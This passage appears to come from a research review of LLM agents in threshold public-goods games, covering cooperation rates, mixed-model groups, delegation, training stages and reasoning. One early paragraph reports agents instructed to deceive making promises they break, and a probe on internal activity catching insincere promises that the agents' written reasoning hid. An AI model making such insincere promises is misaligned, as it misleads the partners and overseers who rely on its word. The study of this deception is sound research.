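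Researchers should calculate success from both the chosen and the executed actions, as Liu and colleagues did. It is also useful to save everything each agent could read when it chose, because staying out may be a sensible response to a false record. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a collection of test games that includes a five-player volunteer's dilemma, tracks what agents predict about one another. Such predictions would help show whether an agent had lost confidence in the others or hoped to free-ride.

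Agents can exploit the difficulty of telling lies from accidents. In the harvesting and cleaning game of Tirapongprasert and colleagues, moves were randomly reversed, so any selfish move could have been an accident. Agents instructed to deceive promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested. Benevolent agents did so in 0.3% of such rounds, and neutral agents never did. But honest agents need a way to explain real accidents. In a two-player game with the same random reversals, neutral agents returned to cooperation after 22% of rounds of mutual defection when they could send messages, and after 9% when they couldn't.

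A private plan can show whether an agent made a promise already intending to break it, as in the follow-up by Shi and colleagues, but the plan is only text that the model wrote. In the two-player game, the deceptive agents' written reasoning didn't reveal whether they meant to keep a promise to cooperate. A classifier that used the model's internal activity separated sincere promises from insincere ones perfectly, although only 25 of the 1,261 promises it was tested on were sincere.

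Liu and colleagues changed both the reports and the executed choices, so the next experiment should test these changes separately. One version would falsify the reports but execute the original choices, a second would report the choices correctly but execute the opposite, and a third would change nothing. With false reports alone, failure would no longer be mathematically inevitable, so any drop in success compared with the unaltered games would measure how much the false reports had reduced confidence.

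## Mixed groups and the margin above the threshold

In the successful equilibria described earlier, contributions add up to exactly the threshold. The group wastes nothing, but every contribution is pivotal, so one missed payment can make the group fail even when every agent keeps its promises and the software works.

### How much margin a group needs

Suppose a group needs one more payment from every member to reach the threshold, and each member independently has a 1% chance of not paying. A group of *n* members then succeeds with probability 0.99^*n*, which is 94% for 6 members and 37% for 100. Groups of either size are more likely to succeed if they can miss a payment and still reach the threshold.

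| Spare payments | Success rate, group of 6 | Success rate, group of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.1% | 36.6% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 73.6% |
| 2 | Over 99.9% | 92.1% |
| 3 | Over 99.9% | 98.2% |

The larger group needs more spare payments to be safe, but fewer relative to its size. One spare payment adds about 17% to what the group of 6 still has to pay, while three add only 3% for the group of 100.

In the collective-risk game with six players and a threshold of 120, suppose the pool holds 108 before the last round and each player must pay 2 more. If the risk of loss is 90%, missing the threshold costs the group about 108 of its remaining 120 units on average. One spare payment of 2 raises the success rate by 5.7 percentage points, which is worth about 6 units to the group. A second would be worth only about 0.2 units, so the group should make only one.

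However, the player who makes the spare payment pays 2 units and receives only a sixth of its benefit, or about 1 unit. The margin is therefore itself a public good, and self-interested players will leave it to others to provide.

The calculation changes if the members are copies of one model, because they may all stop in the same round, as Qwen's agents did in self-play. If six copies always act alike and have a 1% chance of stopping, the group succeeds 99% of the time without any margin, compared with 94% for independent agents. But one spare payment no longer helps. Covering a shared lapse takes six spare payments, or 12 units, which is worth the cost at a 90% risk only if the chance of such a lapse is at least about 10%.

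Paying early is a cheaper protection. If each of the six agents pays 4 instead of 2 in one of the first nine rounds, the pool reaches 120 before the last round, and they can all stop then. The group pays no more in total, as long as its agents notice that the pool is full and stop. But a small lead can be dangerous, as it was for GPT-5.6 Luna's self-play groups, where several agents often skipped the last payment at once.

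### Partners that follow a script

To see how models respond to others' contributions, Huynh and colleagues put one model in a group with five partners that followed a fixed rule. The model's prompt listed every partner's past moves but didn't reveal that they followed a rule. Each of the five models played 50 games with each kind of partner, ten at each of five risk levels from 10% to 90%.

| Partners' rule | Partners' total over ten rounds | Model's best response |
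|---|---|---|
| Always pay 0 | 0 | Pay nothing, because its own 40 units cannot reach 120 |
| Always pay 2 | 100 | Pay nothing if the risk is below 50%, and 20 units if it is above |
| Always pay 4 | 200 | Pay nothing, because the group succeeds anyway |
| Copy the group | 100 | The same as with partners that always pay 2 |

The copying partners pay 2 in the first round. After that, each pays the allowed amount closest to the average of what the other five members paid in the previous round. Those five are the model and four other copying partners, so if the model switches to 0 or 4, the average only moves to 1.6 or 2.4. The closest allowed amount is still 2, so the partners keep paying 2 whatever the model does.

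No model contributed zero in any of the 1,000 games. The models played optimally in 186 games, contributing exactly 20 units each time. They may therefore have found the best response only when it matched their usual contribution.

An agent that doesn't know its partners follow a script has some reason to pay at first, since they might change their behaviour. That reason disappears once the outcome is settled, meaning that the pool is full or could not fill even if all six members paid 4 in every remaining round. With partners that always paid 0 or always paid 4, the outcome was usually settled after round 6. The table shows how much each model paid per game before and after that point.

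| Units paid | Claude | Gemini | Luna | Qwen | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners pay 0, before the outcome was settled | 7.7 | 13.6 | 8.5 | 17.8 | 19.6 |
| Partners pay 0, afterwards | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| Partners pay 4, before the outcome was settled | 14.2 | 10.9 | 4.5 | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| Partners pay 4, afterwards | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 16.2 |

Claude, Gemini and Luna almost entirely stopped paying once it was pointless, while Qwen and Grok continued. Luna also adjusted quickly to generous partners and came closest to the best response. Qwen paid more beside partners that gave nothing (29.9 units in total) than beside partners that paid their fair share (18.1), as if to make up the shortfall, although no single player could. At a 10% risk, this left Qwen with an average of 27 units less than each of its partners.

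Grok's contributions depended mostly on its first move, which it made before it could know anything about its partners. It opened with 4 in about half of its games and contributed 38 units on average in those games. When it opened with 2, it averaged 23.

Gemini contributed 2 units in every round of all 50 games with partners that always contributed 2, and its groups always reached the threshold. With the same kind of partners, Qwen contributed 2 for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth in 47 of its 50 games, and each of these groups missed the threshold by 2 units. Qwen's agents can therefore stop early even when their partners aren't copies of themselves.

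### One agent that stops early

Huynh and colleagues also tested groups that mixed two models, using every pair of models and one to five agents of each. They ran ten games with each mix at each of three risks (10%, 50% and 90%). The table shows the results as Qwen agents replaced those of another model. Each percentage comes from 30 games for a mixed group and 60 for a group without Qwen.

| Other model in the group | No Qwen agents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
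|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 77% | 70% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 37% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 30% | 7% | 3% | 7% | 3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% | 83% |

Groups made up only of Gemini agents never failed, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. When everyone had paid 2 per round and the pool stood at 108, the Qwen agents skipped the last payment 92% of the time. If the five Gemini agents then each paid their usual 2, the total came to 118, just short of the threshold. The Gemini agents had paid their equal share, but one missed payment was enough to make the group fail, a weakness that didn't show up in self-play.

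Groups of five Claude agents and one Qwen agent reached the threshold in all 30 games. The Claude agents contributed about 21.3 units each, only 1.3 above the fair share. Together they contributed about 106, and Qwen's nine contributions of 2 were more than enough to make up the rest. Grok's groups with one Qwen agent reached the threshold just as reliably, but the Grok agents contributed far more.

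Large overpayments became useful when most of the group was likely to stop paying. If five Qwen agents each pay 18 units, the sixth member must pay 30 for the group to reach the threshold, which is more than Claude agents usually paid but normal for Grok agents. Groups of five Qwen agents and one Grok agent reached the threshold in 25 of 30 games, compared with seven when the sixth agent was Claude and none when it was Gemini.

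Qwen stopped contributing early and Grok contributed more than needed, and in mixed groups these tendencies partly cancelled out. At a 90% risk, groups with three agents of each model kept an average of about 16 units per agent, while groups of only Qwen or only Grok agents kept less than 3. Someone who ranked models by their self-play results would reject both and not see that they do better together.

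Of the 385 mixed groups that missed the threshold, 323 included Qwen. Huynh and colleagues calculate that 92% of those 323 would have succeeded if every Qwen agent that paid nothing in the last round had paid 2 instead. The calculation holds all other moves fixed and changes all of those agents at once, so it doesn't show that changing one agent would be enough. The mixed games used only the standard prompt, and other wordings made Qwen agents less likely to stop paying.

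### Who pays for the margin

A generous member can make a group safer, but others may respond by contributing less. A single Luna agent contributed an average of 10.5 units when grouped with five Grok agents, a Gemini agent 14.6 and a Claude agent 16.1. Each of the three averaged between 19 and 21 units when grouped with five agents of any other model. Qwen's agents did not contribute less when grouped with Grok agents.

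Claude and Gemini made most of their reductions after the pool was full, when stopping harmed nobody. Luna's agents began contributing less while the group still needed money, which worked well for them because Grok's agents kept contributing. At a 90% risk, a Luna agent in a group with five Grok agents kept 30.6 units on average, while each Grok agent kept 5.8.

Luna's response did more harm when its partners were only slightly generous. Groups of six Luna agents succeeded 78% of the time, but replacing one with a Claude agent lowered the success rate to 53%, even though the Claude agent paid a little more than its fair share. The likely reason is that the extra payment created a small lead. When the pool in a mixed game stood at exactly 108, Luna's agents skipped the last payment only 1.4% of the time. If a Claude agent had paid an extra 2 by then, one Luna agent could safely skip, but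 more than one might do so.

A margin therefore protects a group only if its members don't each treat the surplus as a reason to contribute less. The safest margin is probably one that agents can't see, such as a threshold in the prompt that is slightly higher than the real one. Nobody appears to have tested this with LLM agents. An earlier deadline might not help by itself, since Qwen's agents could stop contributing in the new last round, but it would help if the developer used the remaining time to ask for any missing contributions.

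### People who send an agent to play for them

People can also play a threshold game by choosing or configuring a software agent beforehand and letting it make every payment. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, using the six-player collective-risk game with a 90% risk. The agents followed simple rules and were not language models.

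| Who made the payments | Groups | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 67% |
| Agents that people chose from a list of five | 15 | 87% |
| Agents that people configured | 8 | 88% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 69% |

Three of the five agents on the list always contributed the same amount (0, 2 or 4). The fourth contributed only if the others had contributed at least 10 in the previous round, and the fifth only if they had contributed 10 or less. People saw the agents labelled with letters, so no name could suggest which were fair. All five stopped contributing once the pool was full, so they could not contribute too much for long, the way Grok's agents did.

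Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegating works as a commitment, because a person who has already chosen an agent can't give up halfway through when someone else has paid too little. But the study was small. If delegating made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between the 12 human groups and the 23 groups of delegated agents would still occur about 16% of the time.

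The researchers put three people and three agents in each mixed group. They chose agents from successful groups in the configured version, hoping these agents would encourage people to cooperate. The mixed groups did about as well as groups of people alone. The agents' success with other agents apparently didn't carry over to groups with people, much as Gemini's perfect record didn't carry over to groups with Qwen.

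In the mixed groups that failed, 80% of the people thought that humans had contributed more than the agents, when the agents had contributed slightly more. Only 15 people were in those groups, but such a bias could matter in practice if people respond to a failure by removing members that were contributing their share. Most of the people who had delegated also said they would rather play for themselves next time.

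A larger experiment makes delegation look less promising. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) had 460 people play online in groups of four, with a threshold of 80 and a 50% risk of loss if the group missed it. Some chose their own contributions, and others programmed an agent that responded to other members' contributions and the size of the pool. Participants then played an unannounced second game with the same group, and those with agents could reprogram them first.

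When players could pay 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 per round, 91% of the groups that played for themselves succeeded in each game, but only about half of the delegating groups did. When players could pay only 0, 2 or 4, the success rates of the two kinds of groups didn't differ significantly. The delegating groups in that version contributed 91.8 on average in the first game and 79.9 in the second, which was almost exactly the threshold.

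When totals vary widely around an average equal to the threshold, about half of the groups will fall short. If totals followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, for example, groups would have to average about 93 for 90% of them to reach 80, or about 3 extra units from each of the four players. People who played for themselves needed a smaller margin because they could watch the pool and adjust their payments.

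Delegation had one advantage when people played more than one game. After failing in the first game, people who had used agents raised their contributions in the second, while groups without agents tended to contribute less. The lower risk may also explain some of the difference from the 2022 results. At a 50% risk, reaching the threshold is worth no more on average than contributing nothing, so some groups may have chosen not to try.

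The harm a mistake does also depends on whether it happens before or during play. *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma is better* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model in which players imitate successful strategies but sometimes make errors. Every kind of error made groups less successful. Errors in individual rounds did more harm than picking the wrong ready-made agent when the chance of an error was below about 45%, and more harm than configuring an agent wrongly when it was below about 16%.

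This is probably partly because a person who plays ten rounds has ten chances to make a mistake, compared with one for a person who picks an agent. The wrong agent may also happen to make the right payments. The same could be true of language models, which can make a mistake in any round if they choose every move, but only before the game if they write their strategy as code.

### When people adapt to the machines

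If agents reliably contribute, people may decide that they don't have to. *The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) studied this with another mathematical model, in which adaptive players represent people and artificial agents contribute with a fixed probability. When the risk was high, the adaptive players contributed much less beside cooperative agents and more beside uncooperative ones. When the risk was low, cooperative agents made the group more successful without changing how much the adaptive players contributed.

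In this model, the agents in a group either all contribute or all hold back. Suppose a group of three people and three agents needs three contributors, players have a 90% risk of losing their money if the group falls short, and contributing costs 10% of a player's money. If the agents contribute 90% of the time, the people's contributions matter only in the other 10% of games. Even a person who is sure that the other two people will contribute saves just 9% of their money on average by joining them, which is less than the cost. The people therefore have no reason to contribute, and the group falls short whenever the agents hold back. If the agents contributed only half the time, the same person would save 45% and should contribute.

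Whether agents help also depends on whether they replace people or are added to the team. Replacing three members of a six-person team with agents removes three people who might have contributed, while adding three agents to a team of three removes no one. In the model, adding agents always helps a team that could not have reached the threshold on its own. For other teams, mixing in agents generally raised success only when the risk was low.

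People may change their behaviour even when no agent is playing. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) barred some participants in Bonn from using AI and told them either that the same rule applied to everyone or that some group members might consult it. In a linear public goods game, those who knew that others might use AI contributed an average of 7.39 of their 20 tokens, about 22% less than the 9.53 contributed by those who knew that nobody could.

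The same people played a weakest-link game, in which everyone's benefit depends on the lowest effort any member chooses. One player's extra effort can't make up for another's low effort, so the group can't build a margin. Average effort was about 18% lower when others might use AI (10.4 hours out of 20) than when they could not (12.62 hours), although Atella-Suri and Kube had expected AI to help by pointing players towards the best outcome for everyone. When others might use AI, participants also expected less effort from them and felt less close to them.

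Neither game is a threshold public goods game, where lower expectations could do more damage. A group that normally contributes just enough would miss the threshold if its contributions fell by 20%. To withstand that fall, it would normally have to contribute at least 25% more than the threshold.

The participants had some reason to be unsure what AI would recommend. When Atella-Suri and Kube asked two chatbots about the weakest-link problem 100 times each, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended no effort in 81 replies, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended maximum effort in 95. If three members followed Gemini's usual advice and one followed ChatGPT's, the three would earn nothing and the fourth would keep their own 20 coins. Each would earn 32 coins if all four followed Gemini's.

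## Differences between models: size, reasoning, training and visible history

Replacing one Gemini agent with a Qwen agent made most collective-risk groups fail, so anyone assembling a group would want to know in advance which models will do well. Testing every combination is expensive. It would be easier to predict performance from what developers already know, such as a model's size and training, whether it reasons before answering, and how much of the game's history it can see.

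### Size

Kumar and colleagues tested 41 open models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, in six games. Besides group size, they estimated how several properties of the models and prompts affected a group's score, which runs from 0 at the group's best outcome to 1 at the selfish equilibrium. Each estimate holds the other properties fixed.

| Property | Change in distance from the group's best outcome | 95% interval |
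|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many parameters | −0.058 | −0.099 to −0.016 |
| Prompt to consider what other players think | −0.035 | −0.040 to −0.030 |
| Prompt to think step by step | +0.003 | −0.002 to +0.008 |
| Version of the model that reasons before answering | +0.021 | −0.067 to +0.110 |

Larger models came closer to the best outcome, but the effect was modest. Going from the smallest model to the largest lowered that distance by about 0.12, slightly less than the advantage of Google's Gemma 4 family over the average family. Prompting a model to consider others' thinking helped about as much as making it four times larger.

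Asking agents to think step by step made no difference. The prompt also told them to write nothing outside a fixed reply format, so they may not have done much extra reasoning.

These figures are averages over six games, only some of which have a threshold. In the collective-risk game, ten players with 1,000 tokens between them must contribute a total of 100 over ten rounds or face a 50% chance of losing their savings. A player who contributes 1 token per round in a successful group keeps 90. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 50 on average.

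Some of the small models, including the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, contributed 8.7 to 9.8 tokens per round. They would have reached the threshold easily but kept only 2 to 13 tokens each, far less than if they had all contributed nothing. Some larger models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, contributed between 1.0 and 2.1. In this game, larger models seem to do better mostly because they waste less. They may not reach the threshold more often, since a group that averages exactly 1 token has no margin.

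Kumar and colleagues give the fair share as about 1.25 tokens per round, but 100 tokens divided among ten players and ten rounds is 1. Their figure would be correct for eight players, and some prompts for the other games still mention eight, so it is probably left over from an earlier version. If the score treats 1.25 as the best outcome, a group whose members each contribute exactly 1 token per round would be scored as a fifth of the way towards contributing nothing, although it had played perfectly. The error is too small to affect the contrast between contributing 1 token and contributing 9.

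A high score in this game is also hard to interpret as selfishness. Contributing the fair share is an equilibrium too, because a self-interested player would give up as many as 50 tokens to secure the group's success. An agent far from the best outcome has therefore failed to coordinate or calculate, and it may have contributed too much.

### Do games predict teamwork?

Kumar and colleagues then tested the same models on a data analysis project. Four teams of two or three agents took turns preparing a dataset, building a statistical model, evaluating it and writing a scientific report. All four teams shared one budget, and if it ran out too early, the report could be left unfinished. Because the data were synthetic, the researchers knew what a correct report would contain. GPT-5.4-mini graded the reports from 17,388 runs for accuracy, quality and completeness.

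The table shows how each grade, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in a model's behaviour in each game. The estimates control for the model's size and its results on three standard ability tests.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort in the weakest-link game | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Contributions in the collective-risk game | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
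| Withdrawals in the O-Ring game | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Tokens taken from a common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| The same, when players can punish each other | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Contributions to the group's pool in the linear game | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

The collective-risk game predicted very little, possibly because the measure was the average contribution. Contributing more is good up to 1 token per round and wasteful after that, so a model that contributed nothing and one that contributed 9 were both far from ideal, but at opposite ends of the scale. A model's success rate, or its distance from the fair share, would be a fairer test of whether threshold games predict teamwork.

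The O-Ring game was the most consistent predictor, and it has a threshold as well. Its name comes from the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Two teams of five share a pool of 200 units, and each player withdraws 0 to 10 units, at a cost of 1 each, to do their part of the work. A team's output is

1000 × (share of the pool that remains) × (the five withdrawals, each divided by 10, multiplied together).

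If both teams produce at least 50, every player receives 20. If everyone withdraws 6, each team produces about 54 and each player earns 14. If one player withdraws 5 instead, that team's output falls to about 46 and nobody receives the reward. If everyone withdraws 10, both teams succeed but each player earns only 10.

Models that withdrew more produced worse reports by all three measures. Kumar and colleagues see high withdrawals as a sign that a model uses up shared resources, which would also hurt teams that share a budget. But the team needs withdrawals to reach 6 units, so withdrawing more is wasteful only above that level. The result therefore doesn't show that models that reach the threshold in the game also write better reports.

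The largest estimates in the table are the least believable. The two common-pool games are nearly identical, yet their estimates for quality are large and in opposite directions, which often happens when a regression includes two measures of almost the same thing. Also, only 41 models support the estimates for six games and five measures of size and ability. The formula treats thousands of runs by the same models as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the published intervals suggest.

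A better test would be to use the games to predict the report grades of a model family left out of the regression. If those predictions were accurate, the games would be a quick way to screen models. One round of all six games takes about a minute and a half, compared with ten minutes for a single run of the science task.

### Training and the volunteer's dilemma

To make a chatbot, developers usually train a base model to predict text, then train it further on example answers, and finally adjust it using human preferences or other rewards. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared all three stages in seven families of small models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. This Liu is not the one whose experiment inverted agents' moves.

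Copies of each model played seven games for 200 rounds. The prompt stated that another round was 99% likely and that the goal was to earn as many points as possible in the long run. Agents saw either the last two rounds or the last forty, and gave a short rationale before each choice.

Two of the games have thresholds. In the volunteer's dilemma, three players each received 2, 4 or 8 points if anyone volunteered, and each volunteer paid a cost. The table gives the average volunteering rates with forty rounds visible. The last two columns show the probability of volunteering in the symmetric equilibrium of a single round, and the shared probability that would earn the group the most if the players chose independently.

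| Cost as a share of the benefit | Base models | After example answers | Final models | Equilibrium | Best for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 81% | 52% | 46% | 65% | 80% |
| 37.5% | 77% | 49% | 43% | 39% | 65% |
| 62.5% | 75% | 44% | 37% | 21% | 54% |
| 87.5% | 70% | 42% | 34% | 6% | 46% |

Final models volunteered far less than base models at every cost, and most of the difference was already there after training on example answers. If agents volunteered independently at their own family's average rate, this drop would hurt groups at the lowest cost but help them at the highest. At the lowest cost, groups of base models would have a volunteer in 94% of rounds and keep 84% of the benefit on average after costs, while final models would have one in 79% and keep 73%. At the highest cost, base models would still have a volunteer more often (90% against 68%), but would keep only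 28% of the benefit, compared with 39% for final models, because more of their agents would pay a cost equal to 87.5% of the benefit.

However, the agents may not have chosen independently. If three players took turns volunteering, each would volunteer in a third of the rounds and the group would always have a volunteer. At the highest cost, each player would then keep 71% of the benefit. The final models volunteered 34% of the time, almost exactly the rate perfect turn-taking would produce, but groups that often had no volunteer could equally have produced that rate. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the groups succeeded in this game.

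The families also differed a lot. At the lowest cost, volunteering fell from 97% to 17% in the DeepSeekMath family but rose from 36% to 54% in InternLM2. In the Zephyr family, it rose from 51% to 64% at the lowest cost and fell slightly at the highest.

Some of the base models may have had a response bias unrelated to cooperation. With forty rounds visible, the base version of SmolLM2 chose the cooperative action at least 99% of the time in five different games, whatever the payoffs. But it almost always made the lowest claims in the traveler's dilemma, where two players each claim an amount, the lower claimant gets a bonus, and cooperating means making a high claim. The model may have favoured a list position or label that happened to match the cooperative action in the other games. Repeating the games with the options in a different order would test this.

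### Why training affected joining less

The other threshold game, called Assurance, is a stag hunt for three players. Staying out always earns 3 points. Joining earns 5% to 40% more if enough players join and nothing if too few do. Half of the settings required two players to join, and the other half required all three. The table again uses forty visible rounds. Its last two columns show how likely each of the other players must be to join for joining to be worthwhile in a single round.

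| Extra reward for success | Base models | After example answers | Final models | Needed if two must join | Needed if all three must join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 87% | 81% | 85% | 47% | 85% |
| 20% | 86% | 78% | 80% | 59% | 91% |
| 10% | 87% | 72% | 70% | 70% | 95% |
| 5% | 87% | 75% | 76% | 78% | 98% |

Final models joined 2 to 17 percentage points less often than base models in Assurance, and volunteered 34 to 39 points less often in the volunteer's dilemma. The Assurance gap is small partly because the InternLM2 family's joining rate roughly doubled with training. Without that family, the gaps are 10 to 26 points in Assurance and 42 to 47 points in the volunteer's dilemma, so the games still differ considerably.

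The likely reason is that players refuse to volunteer only out of greed and refuse to join a stag hunt only out of fear. An agent that has watched its partners volunteer for many rounds can hold back and still receive the benefit, but one that has watched them join a stag hunt has more reason to join. If training makes models pay more attention to their own payoffs, volunteering should fall much more than joining, as it did.

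The models' responses to the reward also fit this explanation. Base models joined equally often whether success earned 5% or 40% extra, while final models joined more often for the largest reward than for the smallest. When success requires everyone to join and earns only 5% extra, an agent risks 3 points to gain 0.15, so some caution is reasonable.

Training can also raise cooperation. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5 in a ten-round linear game, which has no threshold. Models trained to follow instructions contributed more than base models in the first round and still did in the second half of the game. This may differ from Liu and colleagues' results because Teo's games were much shorter, but the models and prompts also differed.

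For one model family, Liu and colleagues also studied training beyond the final stage of their main comparison. When developers rewarded the model for following instructions precisely, its average cooperation across five games rose from 39% to 53%, with forty past rounds visible. More training therefore does not always make an agent less cooperative.

### How much of the past agents can see

The two tables compare training stages among agents that could all see forty rounds of history. Liu and colleagues also measured how cooperation changed when agents saw forty rounds instead of two. Averaged over six of the games, cooperation fell by 1 percentage point for base models, 8 points for models trained on example answers and 11 points for final models. It fell in all seven model families at both later stages, but rose slightly in five of the seven base models.

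This average includes four games without a threshold. In both threshold games, the longer record still lowered cooperation more in final models than in base models. But in Assurance, it affected models fine-tuned only on example answers less than it affected base models.

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that longer records reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. Its games had no threshold. Where cooperation fell, the agents' written reasoning showed less thought about the future but not noticeably more suspicion of each other.

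Old mistakes could cause this in a stag hunt. If each of three players fails to join 1% of the time, a record of the last two rounds contains a failure about 6% of the time, while a record of forty rounds contains one about 70% of the time. An agent that withdraws whenever it sees a failure would usually cooperate with the short record and usually withdraw with the long one. An agent that looks at how often the others joined would not have this problem and could even benefit from the longer record.

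A test with a single decision can miss these effects. In a single choice with no history, final models volunteered about 3 percentage points more often than models trained only on example answers. In repeated play with forty rounds visible, they volunteered 7 points less often. The difference between the two kinds of model shifted in that direction in all seven model families. In the Assurance game, the difference hardly changed, perhaps because a record of successful cooperation gives agents no new reason to stop.

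Developers can easily change how much history agents see, so a useful experiment would have agents play the same threshold game with a record of the last two rounds, the last forty, or only the share of past rounds in which the group succeeded. If agents did as well with only the success rate as with the last two rounds, the problem with long histories would be the details of old rounds.

### Does reasoning make agents free-ride?

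The best-known evidence that reasoning harms cooperation comes from a linear game. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play 15 rounds with 20 tokens each per round. In each round, agents chose between a group whose members could pay to punish or reward each other and a group without this option, then decided how much to contribute to their group's pool. All of the models tested are now old.

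| Model | Type | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
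| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every ordinary one. Agents in groups where cooperation collapsed often wrote in their explanations that contributing nothing would earn them the most, while agents in cooperative groups wrote more about the group's earnings.

But the models also differ in size and training, so reasoning might not be the cause. The three versions of o3-mini are a closer comparison because they differ only in the amount of reasoning. Their contributions rose as the model reasoned more. This is weak evidence that reasoning raises contributions rather than lowering them, since Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the high-effort version only once. The high-effort agents also earned the least of the three and punished each other relatively often.

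Kumar and colleagues compared ordinary and reasoning versions of several open models, in some cases with identical parameters, and found no average difference in how close they came to the group's best outcome. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a harmful effect of reasoning almost twice as large as the benefit of having ten times as many parameters. It also combines games in which reasoning could have opposite effects, and they don't give separate estimates for the collective-risk and O-Ring games.

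Newer models without reasoning may now be as selfish as reasoning models. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *CoopEval* that recent models consistently fail to cooperate in one-shot social dilemmas, with reasoning on or off.

None of this establishes how reasoning affects contributions in a threshold game. Better reasoning should lead to more free-riding in a one-shot linear game, unless the agent cares about the group, but in a threshold game it should sometimes lead an agent to contribute. In the last round of the collective-risk game, with a 90% risk and the pool at 118, an agent should see that contributing 2 units will protect the group and most of its own savings. It should also see that there is no benefit in contributing to a pool that has already reached the threshold.

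Teo's results suggest why skill in linear games may not carry over to threshold games. Larger Qwen models matched the other players' contributions more closely. For each extra token in the others' average contribution, the 32-billion-parameter model gave about half a token more, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model less than a quarter. People who contribute more when others do typically add 0.5 to 0.7 tokens. Such matching can help sustain cooperation in a repeated linear game. But once a threshold is within reach, each extra token from the others reduces what a player needs to add, so an agent that matches them would give more when the group needs less.

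### When contributions pay off only later

*The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games*, a 2026 workshop paper, is the closest test of reasoning ability in a game with a threshold. In its game, contributions earn nothing until the group has put in enough to complete a construction phase. Groups of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which the paper classes as the stronger reasoner, drifted into free-riding and never completed this phase, while groups of Meta's Llama3-8B completed it and began to profit.

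The paper attributes the difference to Qwen's rationality, but it compares only two small, old models from different companies, which differ in much more than how well they reason. Neither is a reasoning model in the current sense. Qwen's failure could also come from too little reasoning. Suppose five agents must each pay 6 tokens to finish a project that will then return 5 tokens per round to each of them for ten rounds. An agent that considers only the current round sees a loss of 6, while one that looks ahead sees a possible gain of 44. Looking ahead gives an agent a reason to contribute when the project would fail without its payment, although the temptation to let others pay remains.

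In this game, cooperation was higher and more stable when agents promised exact amounts, which the others could later check. Vague slogans helped only a little. Among people, numerical messages have been less useful than open chat, but an agent that writes "I will give 6" in a conversation has the advantages of both. Groups that mixed different kinds of agents were also more likely to finish construction than uniform ones, perhaps because a few willing contributors could cover the early stages while the others still held back.

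A cleaner test would have one current model play a linear game and a threshold game with the same stakes, with its reasoning switched on and off in each. If reasoning lowered contributions in the linear game, but in the threshold game helped groups miss the threshold less often and contribute less to pools that were already full, then the free-riding that worried Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues would result from the game they chose.

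## What spreads when agents copy the successful

The mix of models in a group can change. A user whose assistant earns little may switch to a friend's model or copy the friend's instructions, and a company may replace its weakest agents with copies of its best. Researchers simulate this by letting agents, or the people who run them, compare payoffs and adopt the setup of someone who earned more. Whether contributing spreads or dies out then depends on who compares themselves with whom.

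### The copying rule

The two main studies of copying in threshold games with language models use the same rule. An agent looks at another agent, picked at random, and copies it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × payoff difference)),

where the payoff difference is the other agent's payoff minus its own, and β is the strength of copying.

In the five-player game with exactly three contributors, each contributor earns 6 and each free-rider earns 10. If β is 1, a contributor that looks at a free-rider copies it 98% of the time, and a free-rider that looks at a contributor copies it 2% of the time. If β is 0.1, the probabilities are 60% and 40%. If β is zero, both are 50%, and only chance determines which behavior spreads.

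The effect of a given β depends on how a study scales payoffs. Huynh and colleagues set β to 1 in a game where players start with 40 units, so an agent has an 88% chance of copying another that earned 2 units more. Willis and colleagues also set β to 1, but they first rescale payoffs so that the worst possible result is 0 and the best is 1. An advantage of the same relative size, 5% of the scale, then gives only a 51% chance of copying, and the largest possible advantage gives a 73% chance.

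### Why the lowest contributor comes out ahead

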